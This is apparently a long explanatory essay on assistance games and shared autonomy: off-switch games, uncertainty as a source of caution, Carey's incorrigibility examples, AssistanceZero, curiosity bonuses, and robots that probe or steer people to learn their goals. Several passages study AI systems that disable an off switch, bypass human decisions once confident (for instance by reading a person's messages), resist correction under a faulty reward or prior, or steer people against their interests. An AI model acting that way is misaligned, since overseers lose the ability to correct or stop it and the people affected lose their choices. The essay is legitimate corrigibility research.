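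Whether this works then depends on C. If C were 0.8 on the first day, no κ would work. The posterior is a poor choice for C, because an assistant that assumes β = 3 would be 99% sure that the kitchen was the goal after the pacing person's second step. Zurek and colleagues' measure would do better. With b at 2, it gives the assistant no share for the first two steps, however direct they are. But if the person happens to pace in a straight line for ten steps, this measure will also give high confidence in the wrong goal.

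Designers of these systems still have to choose other constants, and their choices differ widely. The most visible is the curve that turns confidence into control. Fu and colleagues' assistant takes a 0.1 share of control when it is 90% sure, so that the person can always override it. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) has the same aim but lets the assistant's share rise to 0.8, and the person can hand over control by giving no input. The designer also has to choose the prior and, unless the system estimates it, the rationality parameter.

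The person can set at least one of these constants. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries used spoken instructions to change the function that divided control between them and the assistant. Someone steering an arm can feel when the assistant is helping too much and say so. Setting κ this way would be harder, because people are less likely to notice lost options.

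## Assistance games, where caution comes from uncertainty

Even when confidence sets the weight, the designer must still choose κ, the value of a bit of choice. Perhaps the assistant doesn't need a separate term for choice. If it maximises the person's expected reward and accounts for its uncertainty about their goal, it will often keep their options open anyway, because that is the best way to serve a goal it doesn't know yet.

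In the four-room hall, this is the case w = 0. The assistant's objective doesn't include options, but it still keeps all four doors usable, which is worth 0.6, until the probability p of its best guess exceeds 0.6. The open doors are valuable because the person knows where they are going and can act on it.

Keeping options open is also valuable if the assistant may learn more. Suppose β is 1 and the person has taken one step towards the kitchen, so p is 0.48. There is a 32% chance that their next step also goes that way, which would raise p to 0.71 and make clearing the path the better plan. Otherwise the assistant will keep the doors usable, which is worth 0.6. Waiting for the next step is worth 0.32 × 0.71 + 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.635 on average, so the assistant waits if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.035.

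A question can be worth much more. If the person answers truthfully, the assistant clears the right path and they get 1, minus whatever the question cost them. The assistant asks first if

cost of asking < 1 − the larger of p and 0.6

The limit is 0.4 while p is 0.6 or less, and 0.13 when p is 0.87. On the day the person is only pacing and the assistant wrongly assumes β = 3, it will ask before blocking any doors if the penalty for asking is below 0.13. On the day they have already asked for the kitchen, it clears the path at once. No fixed weight on choice could produce the right action on both days. But if the pacing person takes a second step the same way, p rises to 0.993 and the assistant asks only if the penalty is below 0.007. The assistant places less value on asking as it becomes more confident in its guess, even when the guess is wrong.

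### A reward that only the person knows

The standard model of such an assistant comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and an assistant, and consists of

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
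- a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person can see
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that pays both players the same amount
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

Because the players share one reward, both gain when the person teaches and the assistant learns, without any extra term for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paper clips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paper clip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead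 it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, losing 0.02 on their own items and gaining 4.1 on the robot's.

In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5. An assistant that uses ordinary IRL would misread this person, because it assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them.

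The same paper proves that solving the game amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. The assistant therefore has a best strategy that depends only on the state of the world and the assistant's posterior over θ, so the posterior replaces the separate mixing weight. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the paper concedes is infeasible with real people. In practice, designers usually choose a model of how the person behaves and find the assistant's best response to it.

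### The off switch

The best-known example of this kind of caution is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gives a robot three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its planned action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the person knows which case it is and decides rationally, they allow the action when it is worth +1 and stop it when it is worth −2, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The robot's next best choice is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it gains 0.6 by waiting.

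Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. Waiting gives the robot an accurate answer before it acts. Being stopped is no loss by the robot's own objective, since a rational person stops it only when the action would have hurt them.

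People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability m, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − m) − 0.8 × m = 0.6 − 1.4m

This is 0.46 if they are wrong 10% of the time and 0.18 if they are wrong 30% of the time. If they are wrong more than 43% of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off. The next table shows how much error the robot will tolerate as it grows more confident that the action is good.

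| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Waiting is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.2% |

A constant error rate is a crude model, since people are less likely to get a decision wrong when a lot depends on it. Noisy rationality allows for this. Under this model, waiting in the original case of +1 and −2 is worth 0.51 at β = 2, 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.5, and the gain disappears when β is just below 0.2.

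If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes, on average, to allow an action when its value rises slightly. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were unrelated to that value. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. σ² and responsiveness are both small, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

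Inflating σ² strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but in the paper's simulations the person gets the most value when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. Inflated uncertainty therefore acts as a mixing weight, and a designer who uses it has to decide how much value to give up for the added caution.

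Whether the person and the robot agree also depends on what each can see. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which this kind of agent handles shutdown correctly, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

### The prior in place of the weight

In an assistance game, the designer builds their doubts into the prior. Suppose the designer of the hall robot gives a 44% chance that the person is only pacing, in which case their steps are random and provide no evidence of where they want to go. After one step towards the kitchen, an assistant that otherwise assumes β = 3 now gives the kitchen a probability of just under 0.6, down from 0.87 without the possibility of pacing. It therefore keeps the doors usable, as it would have done with a weight of 0.135 per bit. When the person asks aloud for the kitchen on the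 other day, the request makes pacing very unlikely, and the assistant clears the path.

This is better than a fixed weight because the 44% chance of pacing is a claim about people that a designer could check by observing them, and because evidence can overrule it. The protection is still limited. After the first step, a person pacing at random will take two more steps in the same direction a quarter of the time, and that raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.84.

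The arrangement also removes the incentive to push boxes into people's way to make them turn. The assistant's score is the person's own reward, and putting a box in their path doesn't raise it. If the assistant accounts for its own push, it also learns little from the turn about where the person wants to go. This assumes that the assistant's actions don't change what the person wants.

Choice maximisation then looks like the special case of an assistant that knows almost nothing. Suppose all four rooms are equally likely to be the goal, reaching the right one is worth 1, and the assistant learns nothing from the person's steps. Leaving k rooms reachable is then worth k ÷ 4 in expected reward, and its empowerment is log₂ k bits. Both measures rise with k, so they rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. An even chance of leaving one room or four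 averages 1 bit, the same as leaving two for certain, but the gamble has an expected reward of 0.625 and the certain outcome only 0.5.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, proves a more general connection. It uses effective empowerment, the measure behind the code-completion threshold, applied here to the person's actions and later states. The theorem makes four assumptions:

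1. The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over ways of spreading reward across the states.
2. Given unlimited time, the person can reach every state.
3. The person is noisily rational, with rationality β.
4. The discount factor is close enough to 1, so that the assistant looks far ahead.

Under these assumptions,

average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and the average runs over all the reward functions the person might have, on a scale from 0 to 1.

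The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, so they act almost at random when nothing they do makes much difference to their reward. Their actions then carry little information about what they want. In the long run, the actions can't carry more information about later states than about what the person wants. So if the actions carry a lot of information about later states, the person must be getting a reasonable amount of reward.

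The theorem sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. With β = 1, an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54, and 0.01 guarantees at least 0.27. Raising empowerment raises this guarantee but not necessarily the reward, since the theorem allows an assistant with empowerment 0.04 to deliver 0.6 and one with 0.01 to deliver 0.8. The average is taken over goals, so a person with a particular goal may get much less than the guarantee.

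The second assumption rules out much of what makes options worth protecting. The proof uses it to treat the distant future as independent of the present state, which can't be true if a robot has wedged a door shut for good. The first assumption is even less realistic, since few people are as likely to want the broom cupboard as the kitchen. Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for some other priors, but in general would need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. Calculating that term requires estimating what people want, which choice maximisation was supposed to avoid.

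The experiments used simulated people. In Du and colleagues' grid of blocks, with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the older empowerment assistant, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it earned much more reward, and the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an assistant passed ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook that imitated human play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

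| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method came first in every kitchen, with 21% to 40% more reward than the random assistant, but the alternatives were weak. The assistant that inferred a reward did no better than the random one in two of the three kitchens, so the table is little evidence of how a good goal-inference assistant would compare. The theorem doesn't explain the result either, because a cook who wants to serve dishes doesn't have a uniform prior over rewards.

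One behaviour in the Coordination Ring suggests another explanation. The assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does, so an assistant that maximises it tends to follow the person's lead. Its actions therefore reflect some information about the person's goal, even though it never represents that goal explicitly.

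### When the assistant has learned enough

In an assistance game, the assistant defers to a person only as long as it can learn something it needs to know from the person's decision. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no reason to let anyone stop it, and it may resist correction. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in their conclusion. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's reward. If it had another, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the earlier example can find out whether the action is good, perhaps by reading the person's messages, but doing so lowers the expected value by c. Finding out is then worth 0.6 − c, while waiting for the person is worth 0.6 − 1.4m. If the person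 errs 10% of the time, the robot bypasses them whenever c is below 0.14.

A defender can reply that the person is better off with the robot that read their messages. At a cost of 0.05, they get 0.55 from that robot and 0.46 from the one that waited. If they mind having their messages read, or would rather make the decision themselves, those preferences belong in their reward, and the robot should count them. In the hall, an assistant that is sure the person wants the kitchen *ought* to stop protecting access to the other doors. The copilot hovered over the landing site because it never stopped protecting the pilot's other options.

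An assistant's caution depends on how uncertain it is about the decision in front of it. A robot that has no idea what colour curtains someone wants can still be sure that they want a wall knocked down. So another reply, that an assistant will never finish learning what a person wants because people's goals are too detailed, is true but doesn't help much.

The defence therefore depends on the assistant's confidence being justified. Suppose the assistant gives the action a 0.99 chance of being good when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. The assistant will act without waiting, because at that confidence it would wait only if the person erred less than 2% of the time. Acting gives the person −0.2 on average, whereas waiting would have given them 0.53.

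### When the prior or the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of small games built around such mistakes. In the first, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do.

In 90% of cases the robot has the right formula. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes it use 2 + 52θ, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot doesn't know θ either, and its wrong formula keeps its posterior over θ from converging on the true value. Even a correct posterior wouldn't help, because the risky action looks better than the safe one for either value of θ, so nothing the person says can change the robot's choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the outcome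 is worth −50, which takes 2.5 off the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the average is below zero whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey makes no difference, for the same reason. Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now steer towards the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores them. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

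Hard-coding also fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down helps if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its reward, but not if doing so would slightly raise it. Carey leaves the problem unsolved, but concludes that a shutdown command should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, because the command exists for the case where everything else has failed.

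Carey adds that a wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong formula. The off-switch theorem depends on the prior, because the robot gains from waiting only if it assigns some probability to the action being harmful. If the designer's prior gives harm zero probability, no evidence can raise it. The assistant whose model didn't include the fuse box fails in the same way.

The natural repair is to widen the prior to include doubts about the reward formula and the person's rationality. Carey objects that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. The approximations that make it tractable could contain errors of their own. He also discusses Milli and colleagues' proposal that the robot first follow the person's suggestions for a fixed number of steps and check whether its model predicts them. Like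 Zurek and colleagues' test of whether any known goal fits, this check can catch some errors, but he argues that a system that handles only some kinds of error will remain incorrigible with respect to the others.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection. An assistant may be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that they have one. If some of a person's values can't be compared on a common scale, the function the assistant is trying to estimate doesn't exist. A designer could add less tidy models of the person to the prior, but the assistant would still choose actions by averaging over whichever models the designer thought to include.

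### Solving the game at scale

Even with a good prior, exact planning in a POMDP is intractable except in small problems, because the assistant has to consider every future observation and how it would change its beliefs. For years, researchers studied assistance games in small grids with at most about ten possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

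The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It could build a house it had been shown, but it hardly helped when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. This inaction came from noisy training and had nothing to do with what the person needed, though an observer might mistake it for caution.

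AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward, and the search uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The table shows results with a simulated builder on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

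| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

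These results show that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, at least for this kind of task, but they don't test the harder objections. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about as good as possible. A misplaced block is also easy to remove, so the assistant had little need to protect anyone's options. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the approach needs an accurate model of how people behave, and they found that the best model combined imitation of human play with search.

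Two papers from July 2026 cover cases that are easier to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person chooses actions that reveal the goal and the robot interprets them that way. The robot then learns the goal in a single step, and the rest of the game can be solved exactly. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. The caution that comes from uncertainty also ends after that step, so presumably a lot depends on the person signalling as the robot expects. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with which a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly can each learn a near-optimal strategy.

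*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact planning with a short look ahead for assistants built on language models. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement over acting now is larger than a penalty for asking. This is the same rule as in the four-room hall, but with estimated values.

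On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often chose to answer first and let them correct any mistake. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think.

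Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the system's penalty for asking a question, which affects the assistant's caution much as a mixing weight would. In the hall, the assistant asks whenever p is below 0.95 if the penalty is 0.05, but only when p is below 0.7 if the penalty is 0.3. People know what it is like to be interrupted, so they are better able to choose a penalty for a question than a value for a bit of choice.

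## Curiosity, questions and steering people to reveal their goals

A penalty for asking sets how much a question has to be worth, but an assistant also has to decide which question to ask. In active learning, it usually chooses the question or action with the largest expected information gain about the person's goal. This is the amount by which the assistant expects its uncertainty to fall:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

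Entropy is −P × log₂ P, added up over the possible goals. Before the person in the hall has moved, each of the four rooms has a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 2 bits. Suppose two of the rooms are on the left and two on the right. If the assistant asks whether the room is on the left, either answer leaves two equally likely rooms, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. If it asks whether the room is the kitchen, there is a 0.25 chance that the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three equally likely rooms remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

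### What a bit of information is worth

The left-or-right question reveals more, but the kitchen question is more useful if the assistant can ask only one. After the left-or-right question, the assistant's best guess has only a 0.5 probability of being correct, so it still keeps all four doors usable, which is worth 0.6, the same as without asking. After the kitchen question, it clears the correct path a quarter of the time and keeps the doors usable otherwise, which is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, or 0.1 more than without asking.

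If the assistant can ask more than once, the left-or-right question becomes the better one to start with. Two left-or-right questions (the second about the two remaining rooms) always identify the room and raise the value from 0.6 to 1, while asking about one room at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. But an assistant that plans only one question ahead will never start with the left-or-right question, because the answer alone doesn't raise the value.

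The ideal player of an assistance game needs no separate reward for information, because it plans through every future question and action. Designers of assistants that plan only a few steps ahead often add a curiosity bonus to make up for the uses the planner can't see:

score = expected value + q × expected bits of information

This adds a second mixing weight, q, which is no easier to set than the weight on bits of choice. The one-step planner starts with the left-or-right question only if q is above 0.53. At that setting, the assistant would give up more than 0.5 to gain a single bit, although knowing the exact room, which takes 2 bits, is worth only 0.4.

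A bonus also rewards information that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of eight colours the person would like the hall painted. Asking would give it 3 bits of information about what they want. At q = 0.05, that question scores 0.15 and the kitchen question scores 0.14, so the assistant asks about paint while the person waits with the boxes. Counting light switches caused a similar problem for empowerment.

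### A bonus for disagreement

A well-documented curiosity bonus comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a reward function from a teacher's comparisons between clips of its behaviour. An agent that only repeats what it already rates highly will produce clips that teach it little. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained three reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and rewarded the agent for going where the models disagree:

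total reward = mean prediction + bonus weight × standard deviation of the predictions

bonus weight at step t = 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t

Suppose the three models rate one action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all rate another at 0.51. The standard deviation for the first action is about 0.24, so its score starts at 0.512, just above the second action's 0.51. As the weight decays, the agent switches to the second action, after about 2,000 steps if the decay rate ρ is 0.0001, or about 20,000 if it is 0.00001.

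The decay matters because this bonus rewards uncertainty itself at every step, whether or not anyone resolves it. A bonus for the *fall* in uncertainty would run out. In the hall, it could reward a total of at most 2 bits on average, provided the person's goal stays the same. Liang and colleagues' bonus does shrink as comparisons bring the models into agreement, but the schedule ensures it ends.

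Liang and colleagues also had no fixed scale for reward, since many reward functions fit the same comparisons. They limited every predicted reward to the range from −1 to 1, a convention that gives a starting weight of 0.05 a definite meaning.

They tested the bonus on simulated robot-arm tasks. The teacher was a program that compared clips by their true reward and made no mistakes. The table gives the final success rate, averaged over five runs, under the smaller of two limits on the number of comparisons.

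| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |

The bonus helped in every row, but there were only five runs. The 80% success rate for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so a single run may account for the whole difference. With 1,000 comparisons, the agent closed the door every time with or without the bonus.

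Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates, which halve the bonus roughly every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps, and reported the best results. Like the designers of the lander copilot, they could identify the best setting only because they knew what counted as success.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later method, adjusts the weights as the agent learns. The agent gets separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, about the effects of its actions and about long-run value. Each bonus's weight rises when the agent's current behaviour involves less uncertainty than its recent average, and falls when it involves more. Once the agent has used all the comparisons it is allowed, it stops using the bonuses because it can get no more feedback from people.

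Over ten robot-arm tasks, this agent's success rate averaged 76.1% during training, compared with 60.8% for Liang and colleagues' method and 62.6% for a version of the new agent without any curiosity. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward left the average at 75.5%, so curiosity about what the teacher wanted added very little beyond the other parts. Removing the method's way of choosing which clips to compare lowered the average to 69.3%. The designer no longer has to pick a decay rate, but the tuning rule only keeps the agent about as curious as it has recently been, and doesn't measure whether the benefits of exploring outweigh the downsides for anyone.

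### Information and preference in one unit

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, appears to avoid the second weight altogether. An active-inference agent has no reward function. Its preferences take the form of probabilities, which state how often it would like to observe each outcome. It scores a plan by

average of log₂(preferred probability of the outcome) + expected information gain

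This is the negative of a quantity called expected free energy. Both terms are in bits, so the designer can add them without a coefficient.

The weight is now set by the probabilities in the assistant's preferences, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the assistant in the hall can ask the left-or-right question, which yields 1 bit but interrupts the person. If its preferences give a probability of 0.6 to not interrupting and 0.4 to interrupting, the penalty for interrupting is log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.58 bits, so the assistant asks. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the penalty is 1.58 bits and it stays silent. In general, it will interrupt for 1 bit if the odds against interrupting are below 2 to 1. Two designers who agree that interruptions are bad could still build assistants that behave differently, because one chose more extreme odds.

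The strength of these odds is called the precision of the preferences. Doubling the precision squares the odds, so 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1 and the assistant stops asking, although the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Precision therefore acts as the weight on preferences relative to information. Inferring the preferences from the person's behaviour wouldn't determine this weight either, because the inferred preferences have no fixed scale.

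Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that an agent that minimises expected free energy will gain empowerment along the way, so empowerment doesn't have to be a separate objective. Their example is a small maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

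| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Agent's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| After entering an arm | 1 | 0 bits |

At the start, going left and going right lead to the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. The cue provides 1 bit of information, which makes the two actions different. Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead, so that it visits the cue for the information alone. An agent that planned two steps ahead and wanted cheese would also visit the cue first, even without a curiosity term.

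The example shows that information can increase an agent's control, but it doesn't show that an assistant can do without a term for the person's options. The table lists the agent's own empowerment, calculated from its beliefs. If an assistant learns which room a person wants, it gains control over whether they get there, but the person can still reach only the same rooms as before. The agent in the maze also gives up all its empowerment at the next step, when it goes to the cheese.

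The increase in empowerment also depends on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, every action already leads to different observations, so empowerment starts at its maximum and the cue can't raise it. They suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about. This would also stop an assistant from asking about paint, unless the assistant had preferences about the colour.

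### Probing drivers

An assistant can also gain information by doing something and watching how the person reacts. The approach goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, who applied it to self-driving cars. Their car needs to know whether another driver is attentive, and it may edge into that driver's lane to find out. An attentive driver will usually react, while a distracted one may carry on at the same speed. The car chooses its movements to maximise

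entropy now − entropy afterwards + λ × reward for the driving task

Here λ multiplies the task reward rather than the information term, and Sadigh and colleagues chose its value by experiment. They included the task reward at least for safety, so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it gathered information.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, either paying attention or playing a game on a phone. An autonomous car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. It identified whether drivers were paying attention significantly more accurately than a car that only observed them. When the driver was distracted, the safety term made the autonomous car back off, for example by returning to its own lane.

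Sadigh and colleagues warn that people might not react well to being probed and that it might change them, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive. Later work on driving has continued to use probing. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that probing worked better than passive learning in simulation, but it still assumes that the person doesn't change. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) has a car choose its movements during a lane change to learn as much as possible about the other driver's preferences.

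Sadigh and colleagues expected that in shared autonomy, a robot would deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the person objected. In the hall, the assistant might push a box against the kitchen door. If only someone who wanted the kitchen would object, the push yields 0.81 bits of information, as much as asking whether they want the kitchen. The information term scores both actions equally, so only the task term can discourage the assistant from blocking the door. A curiosity bonus therefore gives the assistant a reason to push boxes into people's way just to see whether they turn, a reason it didn't have in an assistance game.

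### Steering a cook

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, developed the idea for robots that share a task with the person. Their robot looks for critical decision points, which are states where people with different goals would do different things next. It measures how much the predicted next actions differ for each pair of goals and adds up the differences. A state is a critical decision point if the total is above a threshold the designer chooses.

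Suppose the difference is 1 when two goals call for different steps and 0 when they call for the same step. With four rooms there are six pairs of goals. Where the hall divides into left and right, four pairs differ, so the total is 4. Where only someone going to the kitchen would turn off, the total is 3. Information gain ranks the two places the same way, at 1 and 0.81 bits. But if the assistant already knows that the room is on the left, the total at the division is still 4, even though the assistant will learn nothing from seeing the person turn left. Ghose and colleagues see an advantage in a measure that doesn't depend on the robot's current beliefs, because a robot guided by its own uncertainty may explore states that reveal little about the true goal.

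Their main test was a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, from oatmeal to stew. The person and the robot take turns, one action each, and only the person knows what they are making. For this task, the robot's measure of information takes account of everything done so far. On each turn, it

1. simulates up to four actions ahead, alternating between itself and the person and considering the five likeliest actions each time
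2. gives each simulated future a task cost, which is meant to be low when the robot's actions suit many recipes, and an information cost, which is low when the future would change its beliefs about the recipe a lot
3. takes the first action of the future with the lowest total, counting the task cost once and the information cost ten times
4. watches what the person does and updates its beliefs.

The weights of 1 and 10 came from trial and error. The next table shows how many unnecessary steps the two partners took, in addition to an average of 18.7 necessary ones.

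| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which updates beliefs but doesn't steer | 11.0 |

The steering robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The conditions favored the robot, because the true recipe was always on its list and the simulated person followed it without mistakes. Ghose and colleagues also ran two trials with a real robot arm, in which one of the researchers played the cook. Steering took one extra step in the first trial and three in the second, while the other methods took between seven and ten.

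Removing either of the two costs gave results opposite to what their names suggest. With only the task cost, the robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps on general actions, while with only the information cost it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly. Much of the steering evidently comes from the preference for general actions. The robot fetches the things that many recipes need, which leaves the person with the steps that reveal their recipe.

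### What steering costs the person

A simplified version of the kitchen shows how this gives up some of the person's choice to gain information. Suppose the person is equally likely to be making oatmeal or a parfait. Both recipes need a spoon and oats, but only the oatmeal needs salt and only the parfait needs sugar. The person picks at random among the steps their recipe still needs.

| Robot has fetched | Steps left for the person | Bits of choice in the next step | Expected bits about the recipe |
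|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spoon, oats, salt, sugar | 2 | 0.33 |
| Spoon | Oats, salt, sugar | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| Spoon and oats | Salt, sugar | 1 | 1 |

Each item the robot fetches narrows what the person can do next and makes their next action more informative. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment over one step would leave the spoon where it was. But the person can still make either meal, so they lose nothing if options are counted in meals instead of steps. Ghose and colleagues make a similar case for general actions, which are unlikely to harm the person's plans even if the robot has guessed the wrong recipe. A person who needed to fetch the spoon anyway will probably welcome the help.

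This burdens the person more if they haven't decided yet. They could have fetched the spoon and the oats while deciding, but now they have to choose between salt and sugar, and the robot will treat the choice as proof of a goal. Ghose and colleagues list the underlying assumptions as limitations: people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout, and neither partner can wait. An undecided cook violates at least one of these assumptions, much as the person who was only pacing violated those of goal inference.

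Steering can also work against the person. In a second experiment, the robot plays hide-and-seek with a hider who has secretly chosen one of several routes. The robot lets the hider see it, so that they flee towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way they go. With real robots, this method caught the hider in 27 steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 more steps, and simply chasing the hider took 24 more. The experiment shows that a robot can use the method even when its aims conflict with the person's, because it still benefits from learning their goal. But a researcher drove the hider's robot along routes the seeker already knew about, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can resist being steered.

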